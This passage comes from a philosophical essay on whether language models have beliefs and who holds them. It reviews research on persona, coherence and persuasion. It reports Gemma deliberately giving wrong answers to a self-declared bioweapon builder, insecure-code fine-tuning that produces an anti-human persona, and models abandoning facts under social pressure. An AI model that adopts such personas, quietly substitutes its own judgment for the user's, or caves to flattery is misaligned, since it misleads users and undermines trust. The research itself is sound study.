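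A masked belief may also affect behavior that the mask doesn't cover. In another of their examples, a user asks Google's Gemma a multiple-choice question about a virus, says that a correct answer will help him build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. This comment is evidence that it had not simply got the question wrong.

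The range of topics a prompt affects can also help show whether it hides a belief or removes it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99 to about 12 percent. The model is very unlikely to have lost its beliefs about all these subjects at once, so the instruction almost certainly hid them. They also had the model process a scripted conversation in which an AI praises the spiritual power of chakras (energy centers in some Indian traditions) and ends up describing itself as a god. Afterward, the model still answered 95 percent of the general questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions about the conversation's topic fell from 78 percent to zero.

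A change confined to one topic is what we would expect if the conversation had changed the instance's beliefs. Lampinen and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that separated true answers from false ones, even on opposite day. After the conversation about chakras, the answers on that topic switched sides along this direction. But when they used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the activations swung back and forth as the model took each side. They therefore think the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs. The swings count against a lasting change of belief, because the activations changed back without either copy having to be persuaded. They are also compatible with the model being in between believing and not believing, like Tom with his ferry.

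Probes alone can't settle whether a prompt hides a belief or removes it. When Lampinen and colleagues first looked for a direction that separated true from false answers, they didn't include any opposite-day examples. The answers switched sides along that direction on opposite day too, when the prompt had presumably only masked the beliefs. The researchers also tested relatively few conversations. A practical task in the middle of the conversation about chakras would help. If the user mentioned that a friend had sudden chest pain, the model might recommend opening the heart chakra or calling an ambulance, and that advice would be better evidence of its beliefs than another yes-or-no answer.

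## Whether the believer is the model, the conversation or the character

Suppose that on the same morning a language model tells Priya that a herbal remedy prevents colds and tells Omar that it doesn't. Each asks a dozen more questions and gets answers that fit the first one. If both conversations belong to one believer, it has some dispositions of a person who trusts the remedy and some of a person who doesn't, so it seems to be in between. If each conversation has its own believer, the two believers disagree and neither is in between.

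We can't determine from the model's outputs which description to use. A model assigns a probability p(*y* | *x*) to each answer *y* after each text *x*. Let *a* be the text of Priya's conversation so far, *b* the text of Omar's, and *u* whatever either of them might type next. The model's dispositions to answer Priya depend on p(*y* | *a*, *u*), and its dispositions to answer Omar depend on p(*y* | *b*, *u*). Both are parts of the same function. We would predict the same answers whether we attributed the whole function to one believer or each part to its own believer. But the choice determines which dispositions we group together, and so whether they look like the pattern of a belief.

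### Quasi-beliefs and who has them

We can ask who has a model's beliefs before settling whether they are real beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), uses the term "quasi-belief" for this purpose. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret it as behaving like something that believes p. Interpretationists think this is enough for believing p, but Chalmers leaves that open. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the apartment. Schwitzgebel's belief* also doesn't require consciousness, but its conditions on consistency and inference make it harder to have.

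Chalmers argues that a core of consistent behavior is enough for a model to have many quasi-beliefs, even if it has none on topics where its answers conflict. He thinks current models have a fairly large core. His argument replies to the possible objection that models behave too erratically for us to interpret them as believing anything. His position is close to Schwitzgebel's conclusion about Paris and waffles.

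A blog post, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), objects that telling a model to act as a villain instantly inverts its quasi-beliefs. The post argues that if one prompt can do that, we are describing a prediction tied to the context, not a psychological state. But a villain needs most of a helpful assistant's beliefs, such as where the bank is and when it closes. The prompt mainly changes what the character wants. The objection works better for moral opinions, which a villain might reverse.

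Chalmers looks for an owner of the quasi-beliefs that actually processes the user's messages, lasts through the conversation, and forms a single system. It should also have coherent quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and they should be the ones it appears to have. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review his candidates:

- **The model** is the abstract function that the architecture and weights define. Chalmers objects that it could exist without any computer running it, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently in different contexts.
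- **A hardware instance** is a particular machine running the model. One conversation can move from a server in New York to another in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once, so no machine corresponds to one conversation.
- **A virtual instance**, or simply an instance, is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines.
- **A thread** is a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before, even if the provider switches to a different model partway through.

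Chalmers prefers the thread. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance, because a new model that takes over a conversation can't use the internal results that the old one stored and has to process the transcript again to build its own. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. A state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began writing the second line, which ended with that word. If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it might have ended the line with a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a switch of models probably replaces one mind with another, at least if representationalism is true. A dispositionalist has less reason to agree. If the new model would say and infer the same things about the remedy, the belief has survived the switch, even if the new model encodes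 it differently.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything with a mind lasts through a conversation at all. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, call his position illusionism, because it treats the character as a projection in the user's mind. Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored results connect them too. When Llama 3 70B has processed 100 tokens, its next step can draw on

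8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate links to earlier ones, since the model has 80 layers with 8 sets of stored results in each. The number matters less than what the links carry, such as the plan to end on "rabbit". A dispositionalist could also say that the transcript is connection enough, provided that it keeps the later answers in line with the earlier ones.

### One believer for each conversation

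One reply Goldstein and Levinstein give to the argument from instability is that each session with a model produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Suppose you ask a model for poetry one day and start a new conversation to play chess the next. They suggest that the agent playing chess wants to beat you and has no interest in poetry. Both tasks are hard and the model does them well, so beliefs and desires still help explain what each agent does.

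Their example doesn't quite show that there are two believers, because one person could write poems on Monday and play chess on Tuesday. Opposite answers about the remedy are a better test. If one person gave both, we would probably say that he was in between, like Tom with his ferry. But Tom remembers at the office what he planned at home, and his picnic and meeting will conflict on Monday. Nothing from Priya's conversation carries over into Omar's, and a plan made in one can't interfere with a plan made in the other.

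Chalmers makes a similar point with *Severance*, a television series in which people have separate selves for work and home. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he is sympathetic to the view that memory and other psychological connections, rather than the body, make someone the same person over time. If Tom's memories were divided this way, it would be natural to say that two people disagreed about the ferry.

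This argument is weaker when conversations are connected, for example when an assistant saves notes that later sessions can read. Some practical conflict between instances need not weaken it, however. Two instances that edit the same program on opposite assumptions may well break the program, but so may two human programmers, and we would still count them as two believers.

One problem with the reply is that it implies a very large number of short-lived believers. If a million people ask a model about France today, a million believers will think that Paris is the capital, most of them for a few minutes, and all because of the same weights. A developer who corrects a mistake in those weights corrects it in every later conversation, without having to persuade each believer separately. It seems simpler to say that the model has the belief and that each conversation draws on it.

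Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish the standing representations in a model's weights from the representations that become active during a conversation. While people are using the model, only the active representations change in response to evidence. If, as Helton argues, a believer must be able to revise its beliefs, this is a reason to count the instance (the model as it runs in one conversation) as the believer. So beliefs acquired in training seem to belong to the model, and beliefs acquired from a user to the instance.

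Another risk is that any system will look coherent if it is divided finely enough. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* suggests that any continuity may exist only at the level of individual tokens. A believer that lasted for one token could never contradict itself, but it would also have no stable pattern of dispositions. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman therefore look for coherent, fairly simple sets of beliefs and desires that predict behavior without dividing the system too finely. A conversation meets this standard only if the answers in it are consistent with one another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said "iron" and then "cobalt" in a single reply, so treating each conversation as a separate believer would not remove that conflict.

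### Characters that recur

A model can also change character within a conversation and return to the same character in another. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that we can recognize again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The most familiar persona is the helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in its initial training, and that later training brings out and refines the assistant. On their view, a user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates.

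Jan Betley and colleagues found an undesirable persona when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to express anti-human views in conversations unrelated to programming. Other researchers then found directions in models' activations that control this change. Pushing the activations along such a direction makes a model malicious, and pushing the other way suppresses the malice.

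Another candidate for the believer is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the supposedly conscious being that many people write to him about after long conversations with a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin had an open model, Qwen 3 32B, process a conversation of this kind. They then edited some of the internal results the model had stored from its own turns, without changing the text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". On twelve other questions about topics such as experience and AI safety, the average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). This was a small test on one model, but it suggests that a persona is more than a way of talking, since one internal change shifted many dispositions together.

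Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways of counting minds by persona. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which one persona is active, so when a conversation drifts from the assistant to Aura, a new mind replaces the old one. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produce a persona, wherever it appears, so a user who lost her account and coaxed Aura out of the same model again would have found the same Aura. They compare this second case to the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run several copies of an engineer's uploaded mind at once and wipe the copies' memories every day, and it is natural to call all the copies by his name.

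The instance-persona view has trouble explaining memory that carries over from one persona to another. Phineas Gage, a railroad worker, became a very different man after an iron rod passed through his brain, but he kept his memories, and most people would say that he was still Gage. If a user tells the assistant that she is allergic to nuts, and the model later takes on the persona of Aura in the same conversation, Aura can use this information. If Aura were a new believer, it would be odd for Aura to start out with the assistant's belief about the allergy.

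The model-persona view has trouble with contradictions. Suppose one user credibly tells Aura that an event took place after the model's training ended, and another credibly tells it something incompatible. A single mind then seems to believe both p and not-p. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the mind has independent branches, and that differences between them are no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the difference in both cases. This is a fair reply, but it means that nobody can say what Aura believes about the event without specifying a conversation. For anything a model learns from its users, the conversation again seems to be the believer.

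A model can play a role without adopting a persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that models can play historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stay largely the same. Training on insecure code and similar material changes those representations more broadly. So if a user tells a model to play a flat-earther, we don't have to count the flat-earther as a new believer. This fits the idea that the instruction only masks a belief.

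Personas may also lack clear boundaries. The main evidence about how they relate comes from a study of 275 roles in three open models. If characters differ only by degrees, there may be no fact about whether the same Aura has returned, and the model-persona view would no longer provide a way to count believers.

### Playing a character or being one

When asked what made it anxious, a GPT model once described its heart racing and its palms sweating before a speech. It has no heart or palms, so it was presumably playing someone who does. Berger and Dung, in *Mask or Mind?*, compare several views of such behavior that disagree about who has the mental states:

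| View | Who has beliefs |
|---|---|
| Models only repeat patterns from their training text | Nobody |
| Models simulate characters and do nothing else | Only the character, as in fiction |
| Models represent the mental states of the characters they simulate | The character, and possibly the model |
| Models play roles in some situations only | The model, when it isn't just playing a role |

A dispositionalist can't simply attribute the beliefs to a fictional character. The model or the instance has the dispositions, even if describing a character is the best way to predict them. When a user asks the assistant something new, the running model produces an answer, whereas Hamlet has no answer to a question that Shakespeare never considered.

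Berger and Dung distinguish role-playing a character from realizing one, which means having the character's mental states. Chalmers ties this distinction to how persistent the behavior is. If a system never drops a character, adding that it is only acting doesn't help us predict what it will do. Behaviorists faced the same problem with a perfect actor who would bow to the king in all circumstances. Berger and Dung reply that it is an open question how persistent a character must be, and that a difference in internal processing might still separate acting from believing. They also note that Beckmann and Butlin's proposal makes sense only if models realize their personas, since representing someone's beliefs is different from having them. On a dispositional account, the assistant is a much better candidate for a believer than a villain the model stops playing as soon as the user says the game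 is over.

### What each choice means for in-between belief

To see how the choice of believer affects the result, suppose a researcher holds many conversations with a model and asks the same number of questions about the remedy in each. Let *q*ᵢ be the share of answers in conversation *i* that endorse the remedy, and let *q* be the share in all the conversations together. Then

*q*(1 − *q*) = average of *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) + variance of *q*ᵢ.

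The left side measures how mixed the answers are overall. On the right, the average measures how mixed they are within conversations, and the variance measures how much the conversations differ from each other.

Suppose *q* is 0.5, so the left side is 0.25. If the model always endorses the remedy in half of the conversations and never does in the other half, the average is 0 and the variance is 0.25. If it endorses the remedy in half of its answers in every conversation, the average is 0.25 and the variance is 0. Someone who knew only that *q* was 0.5 couldn't tell these cases apart.

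| Believer | Each conversation is consistent, but they disagree | Every conversation is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One believer, in between | One believer, in between |
| The instance | Many settled believers who disagree | Many believers, each in between |
| The persona | Settled believers if each persona always gives the same answer, otherwise in between | In between, unless the persona changes whenever the answer does |

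The table assumes that the model has enough of the pattern of belief to be in between, and is not just a collection of unrelated voices. The order of the answers also matters, because an instance that endorses the remedy six times, reads a clinical trial and then rejects the remedy six times has changed its mind.

We may not have to choose one believer for every purpose. Beckmann and Butlin mention a proposal by Jones and colleagues that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts. If Priya wants to know whether the model's next answer will fit its last one, she should ask about the instance. A health service deciding whether to offer the model to patients should ask about the model. Even if every instance has a settled belief, the instances may disagree, and half of the patients may hear that the remedy works.

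## How coherent language models' answers and decisions are

Priya and Omar received opposite answers about the same herbal remedy on the same morning. Only experiments can show how often models contradict themselves like this and whether their decisions also conflict with their answers. Since 2025, several research groups have compared what models report with what they choose, and others have tried to persuade models to abandon their first answers.

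### One number behind sixteen answers

Different answers don't always conflict. Marta would pay 40 cents, but not 60, for a slip worth $1 if the ferry runs, because her credence that it will run stays at 0.5. Tom's bets change between home and the office, so no single credence explains them. We can test which of them a language model resembles by asking it many questions about one thing and checking whether a single credence predicts all the answers.

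Smolin and Wilder did this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a short profile of an American patient and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted whether one group would score higher on average than another.

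Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the disease (or the werewolf, or the result) was, and one asked for a plain decision, such as whether to recommend a kidney test. The other 12 spelled out when to say yes, using three wordings at four levels of risk. At one level, the wordings for kidney disease were roughly these:

- Recommend the test if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent.
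- Decide whether to test, given that missing a case costs 4 times as much as an unnecessary test.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

These are equivalent for anyone who only wants the best average result. With a credence of *c*, the bet gains 4*c* − (1 − *c*) = 5*c* − 1 points on average, which is positive when *c* is above 0.2.

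Smolin and Wilder then looked for one hidden number *z* for each case, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no prompt *j*, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) = ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)) and β*ⱼ* is positive. A higher *z* therefore always makes a "yes" more likely. Together, α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* fix the tipping point, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and β*ⱼ* alone controls how sharply the answers change around it. If the tipping point is 0.2 and β*ⱼ* is 2, the model will say yes about 16 percent of the time when *z* is 0.1 and about 88 percent of the time when *z* is 0.4.

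After estimating these quantities on some of the cases, they inferred *z* for new cases from the three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the reports from the decisions. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases that had received different answers to a prompt and measured the fraction that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the strongest models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, a single numerical estimate of the probability was over 90 percent as useful as all the other answers combined, so asking such a model for its credence is a good way to learn it.

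The formula might have succeeded only by learning the model's habits with each prompt. Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted a stricter version, which uses the same α and β for every prompt and includes the threshold τ*ⱼ* that the prompt implies:

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α + β · [logit(*z*) − logit(τ*ⱼ*)].

They fitted it on two of the wordings and tested it on the third, or did the same with the three domains. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even when both the wording and the domain were new, accounting for about 60 to 80 percent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate. Weaker models also had different tipping points for equivalent wordings, and often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to recommend the matching action. These differences were mostly absent in the strongest model.

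### What one number leaves out

A good fit shows that a model's answers about a case vary mostly as they would if the model had a credence. For example, the model may recommend a test when the threshold is 5 percent but not when it is 33 percent because it puts the risk at about 10 percent. Schwitzgebel would count a middling credence like Marta's as one way of being in between, but only the variation that *z* fails to predict could come from a state like Tom's.

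Random sampling may explain even that remainder. If *z* gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, sampling alone gives the answer a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and knowing the model's exact credence would not reduce it. In the main experiment, each model answered each prompt only once per case, so the results cannot distinguish chance variation from a real split.

A reversal would be a clearer sign of a split. Suppose a model usually tests Mr. Hall but not Ms. Ortiz when the question is worded in terms of costs, but usually bets that Ms. Ortiz has the disease and not that Mr. Hall does when it is worded in terms of bets. Since a higher *z* always makes a "yes" more likely, the tests imply that *z* is higher for Mr. Hall, and the bets imply that it is higher for Ms. Ortiz. No single value of *z* for each patient fits both sets of answers, wherever the tipping points lie. If the reversal persists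 over many repetitions, the model's confidence about the two patients depends on the wording, as Tom's depends on where he is.

There is some evidence that such reversals didn't follow a common pattern. Smolin and Wilder gave each case a second hidden number, which could have represented, for example, a separate state that guided the bets, but this did not noticeably improve the predictions. However, all 16 prompts were neutral requests, and none came from a user who already favored a remedy, so the experiment didn't test the kind of variation that made models look like Tom.

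The prompts also covered only single decisions about things with two possible states. An agent looking for a bug in one of 50 files would need a credence for each file and would have to act on those credences over many steps. Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case in which they couldn't extract all 16 answers from the model's output. This left only 63 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, and the exclusions may have made the model look more coherent than it was.

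A model's own reasoning can change its credence too. In a separate experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage, which gave

30 × 5 × 5 = 750

estimates per model and domain. About half of the variance in the estimates for a case came from which passage the model had written. Answers that followed one passage also usually predicted each other better than they predicted answers that followed a different passage, although even those were fairly predictable.

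The weights therefore seem to supply a rough credence that each instance refines by reasoning. In the main experiment, the model reasoned from scratch before every answer, so part of the remainder may come from 16 instances with slightly different credences rather than from one divided believer.

### When reports and actions disagree

Earlier experiments found much less coherence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then let them bet up to $100 at the market's odds. Someone who gives an event a 60 percent chance should bet on it if the market gives it only 40 percent. Even the most consistent model bet on the side favored by its own estimate no more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. Six of the seven models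 had bet on the right side of a simple coin toss, so those six could do the task.

The market's odds are evidence, so a model that saw them might reasonably move its estimate toward them. This should make it bet less, but not switch sides. Caution about losing money would also shrink a bet without reversing it. The models' bets were also consistent with each other. When Pal and colleagues varied how much the models were supposed to value additional money, the directions of the bets under the two settings had a correlation of about 90 percent.

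Random errors wouldn't produce such regular bets. The models seem to have reported in one stable pattern and bet in another, which is closer to in-between believing than anything in Smolin and Wilder's results. A cruder explanation is that they followed a fixed habit, such as always betting on the favorite.

Two other tests gave milder results. In one, models answering trivia questions could use a search tool if they were unsure. In the other, a user told them their answer was wrong. Most models searched or backed down more often when they had less confidence in their answers, but the relationship was only moderate. Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between reports and actions, and think both may be partly right. The usual ways of measuring a model's confidence may miss the confidence it acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence.

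*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection between models' answers and decisions without assuming anything about the models' preferences. Four models were given four kinds of medical case, with 200 patients of each kind. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

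If a model's reported probability estimate includes everything relevant that its decision draws on, then once we know the estimate, knowing the decision shouldn't help us predict whether the patient has the condition. All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, but some only slightly. Adding the decision to the estimate reduced the error in predicting patients' conditions by about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, and by about 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's choices shift steadily in one direction as its estimates rise. The choices clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly failed to in one.

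A model can fail the main test without having two conflicting states. Suppose its credence about a patient is 0.3 but its reports vary between 0.2 and 0.4. Its decision is then a second noisy reading of the same credence, and the two readings together tell us more about that credence than one does. Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by inferring *z* from all of a model's answers. When they ran a version of the test with *z* in place of a single report, the most capable models showed only a small violation, below 5 percent on their measure.

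This is one reason their results look better than those of Pal and colleagues, who compared each bet with a separate estimate. Another is that Pal and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two studies also count different things as mismatches. Smolin and Wilder's main formula gives each prompt its own tipping point, so a model equally overcautious about every bet could still score well.

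A model's desires may explain some of the remaining mismatches. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study by Yamin and colleagues, in which models tended to use their own preferences instead of the ones a user specified. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often state their uncertainty accurately but act as if mistakes had almost no consequences, even when the penalties are severe. On Stalnaker's definitions, such a model could have a steady credence and no desire to avoid the penalty.

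### Breaking the rules of probability

A model's credences can also conflict with one another. Let D be the proposition that a patient has a disease and S the proposition that he smokes. By the law of total probability,

P(D) = P(D | S) · P(S) + P(D | not S) · P(not S).

Yamin and colleagues asked models for all the quantities in these equations and found that the two sides often differed considerably. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* also found widespread violations of this law. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that estimates from different conversations often break the rules of probability, but that stronger models are mostly coherent within a single dialogue. We would expect this if each conversation has its own believer.

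Other researchers study how models revise their estimates. Bayes' theorem says how a credence in a hypothesis H should change after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E).

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that, among models that had not been fine-tuned, larger and more capable ones follow Bayes' theorem more closely. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting a model to account for evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian results. With others, the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation.

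It may seem odd that breaking the rules could help. Suppose a model says that 10 percent of patients have a disease, that 90 percent of those with the disease have a certain rash, and that 30 percent of the others do too. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a patient with the rash has the disease is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25.

When asked directly, the model gives 0.4, which contradicts its other estimates. But if only 15 percent of patients without the disease really have the rash, the correct answer is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.135) = 0.4, and one of the model's earlier estimates was wrong. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are inaccurate.

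A dispositionalist doesn't need to worry much about this kind of incoherence. A doctor who recognizes the disease reliably but misjudges how common the rash is in other people still has beliefs about her patients. Her mistake would matter more if she acted on 0.25 in some consultations and on 0.4 in others, because she would then have no steady pattern of treating patients with the rash.

### Stability under pressure

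Most of these experiments used neutral prompts, but belief* also requires dispositions that stay fairly stable unless new evidence comes up. Sokol and colleagues tested this when they talked models out of basic facts. They tried to get 16 models to accept five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. They ran five conversations for each model and falsehood, with up to 20 challenges in each conversation.

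None of the challenges included evidence for the falsehood. Some were claims that the model only repeats its training data and so can't know anything. Others were demands for agreement as a sign of trust, arguments against the model based on its earlier concessions, or criticisms of how it argued. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment.

Every model gave way at least once. Appeals to friendship and trust were enough to sway all eight models from October 2025. Some of the eight from February 2026 resisted these appeals but gave way after further arguments about whether they could know anything.

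Giving way once doesn't show that a model gives way often. If a model had a 10 percent chance of yielding in each run, independently of the others, the chance that it would yield at least once in 25 runs would be

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how often models yield. They also didn't test people in the same conversations. Their conclusion is about core beliefs, which support many other beliefs and which a person would normally keep even if she couldn't answer an argument against them. Someone can have an ordinary belief about the capital of Spain without holding it that firmly.

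It is also unclear whether the models changed their minds or were only going along with the user. The researchers told the models not to agree merely for the sake of argument and didn't count openly hypothetical answers, but a model can go along with a user without saying so. In supplementary material for an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues describe a conversation in which Gemini 3 Pro declared that evolution is false. When the user demanded that it repeat this, it refused and explained that it had been trying to fit in with the user's framework. The user's demands had probably only masked its belief in evolution.

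The same material reports that GPT-5.2 did not give in during any of the 65 turns of the original test. In one reply, it agreed to reason from the premise that the Earth is flat but would not affirm it as a fact. The researchers then used the system prompt to give it a "friendly" personality. After long pressure, it said that it had no justified credence that the Apollo landing happened, and offered 50 percent if it had to name a number. A practical request would show whether this doubt also affected what the model did. For example, the user could have asked for help with a child's timeline of space exploration and checked whether the model left out the 1969 landing.

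*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' words with their choices in the study that used disposable and reusable utensils. The debate and persuasion tests used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. A model either debated another model or went through ten rounds of attempted persuasion by one. The table shows how often the model's stated position and its choice of action changed.

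| What changed | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated position, after debate | 54.7% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 44.4% |
| Stated position, after persuasion | 72.7% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| Action, after debate | 40.6% | 40.0% | 17.8% | 23.9% |
| Action, after persuasion | 43.3% | 37.8% | 19.4% | 25.0% |

GPT-5's statements changed more often than its actions, while Claude showed the reverse pattern. Even if a model's statements and actions changed equally often, that would not prove that they changed together, since the model could change its position on one set of questions and its actions on another. Stated positions tended to shift in the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Partway through, an instance may therefore state its new position while still acting on the old one.

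Models also changed their stated positions when nobody was trying to persuade them. Geng and colleagues had six models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, then asked them 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2 percent of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5 percent. When the models did their own research on the web instead, GPT-5 changed its position on only 1.7 percent, which suggests that its larger shift after reading wasn't just random variation between answers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a dialogue could make models more inclined toward moral relativism and less inclined to endorse mechanistic explanations.

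Small models can be far less stable. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, tried several persuasive strategies on six models, using questions about general facts, medicine and social bias. When the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, changed its position, it did so at the first attempt 82.5 percent of the time. Additional training made some models much more robust. GPT-4o mini reached 98.6 percent on the paper's measure of robustness, and Mistral 7B rose from 35.7 to 79.3 percent. However, Llama models stayed below 14 percent on one of the tests even after training on their own failures.

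### Updating on evidence and yielding to insistence

Changing one's answer in a conversation can be a virtue. Helton's requirement that believers be able to revise their beliefs would exclude a model that never changed its answers. To judge a change, we have to ask how much the new material should have moved the model. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem says that

new odds of p = old odds of p × P(E | p) / P(E | not-p).

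Suppose a model has a credence of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) that lightning can strike the same place twice, and a user insists that it can't. If people would insist on this three times as often if it were true as they do when it is false, the odds should fall to 33 to 1, a credence of about 0.97. Hearing the user repeat the claim ten times should hardly change the credence further, because people who are wrong repeat themselves too. A model that then denies that lightning can strike twice is yielding to pressure. Measurements from a network of lightning detectors would change the calculation.

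By this standard, most of the changes in Sokol and colleagues' experiment look like yielding. Changes made in response to the argument that a model can't check its own training data may be an exception, since doubts about a source's reliability are a reason to trust it less. But that argument applies equally to everything the model has learned. If a model accepts it and suspends judgment about the Moon landing, but still confidently states the boiling point of water, the argument isn't guiding its answers.

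The moral dilemmas are harder to assess because Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models often disagree, and a thoughtful person might also change her mind about some of them after ten rounds of discussion. Their comparison of five persuasive techniques is more revealing. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7 percent of cases when the other model offered information, 65.7 percent when it appealed to empathy, and 64.4 percent when it cited prominent people who held the opposite view. For DeepSeek V3.1, information was the least effective of the five. If the models were mainly responding to evidence, we would expect information to work clearly better than the other techniques. However, an appeal to empathy can draw attention to something morally relevant, such as how much a patient would suffer, so we can't fully separate the effects of evidence and pressure using these figures.

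A better experiment would vary the quality of the evidence and keep everything else the same. One group of conversations could include a sound study of the herbal remedy, another an obviously flawed study of the same length, and a third only the user's repeated insistence. A model that updates on evidence should change its answer a good deal after the sound study and very little otherwise. The user could also argue for the opposite conclusion, to check that the model doesn't just shift toward whatever the user prefers.

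A believer should also be quicker to give up opinions she is less confident in. Pal and colleagues found that asking some models to state their confidence after answering made them more likely to follow this pattern. Huang and colleagues found that asking for confidence made models give way sooner. Both findings could be true, since a model might abandon more of its answers overall and still be quickest to abandon those it is least confident in.

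### How much coherence is enough

Wilder describes two extremes in a blog post about what it takes for a language model to have beliefs. At one, we can't predict anything about an agent's response to one situation from its response to another, and we can't usefully say that it believes anything. At the other, an agent always maximizes its expected utility and updates its credences perfectly, so we can predict everything it does from its beliefs and desires. People fall somewhere in between. Wilder argues that we still need a standard of rationality to compare people with, because any behavior fits some sufficiently strange set of beliefs and desires. For example, a man who bets against every event he calls likely might secretly want to lose money.

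Whether a model passed a fixed threshold, such as a score of 0.9 on Smolin and Wilder's measure of how well one number predicts a model's answers, would depend on the cases as well as the model. A model can easily be consistent about whether an elderly patient with diabetes is at higher risk of kidney disease than a healthy student. If Smolin and Wilder had used only patients with similar risks, the same models would probably have scored lower. A fixed threshold would also separate a model that scores 0.89 from one that scores 0.91, although they behave almost identically. Schwitzgebel found this kind of sharp boundary implausible in the case of a gradually forgotten name.

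Another approach is to require models to be about as coherent as people, so that we don't demand more of them than of ourselves. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that models' estimates often break the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people's do, so those errors alone don't justify denying that models have beliefs. But a comparison with people works only if both take the same test, and Sokol and colleagues didn't include people in their conversations. We can guess that most adults would keep insisting that 2 + 2 = 4, but we can't guess how many would tell a persistent stranger what he wanted to hear.

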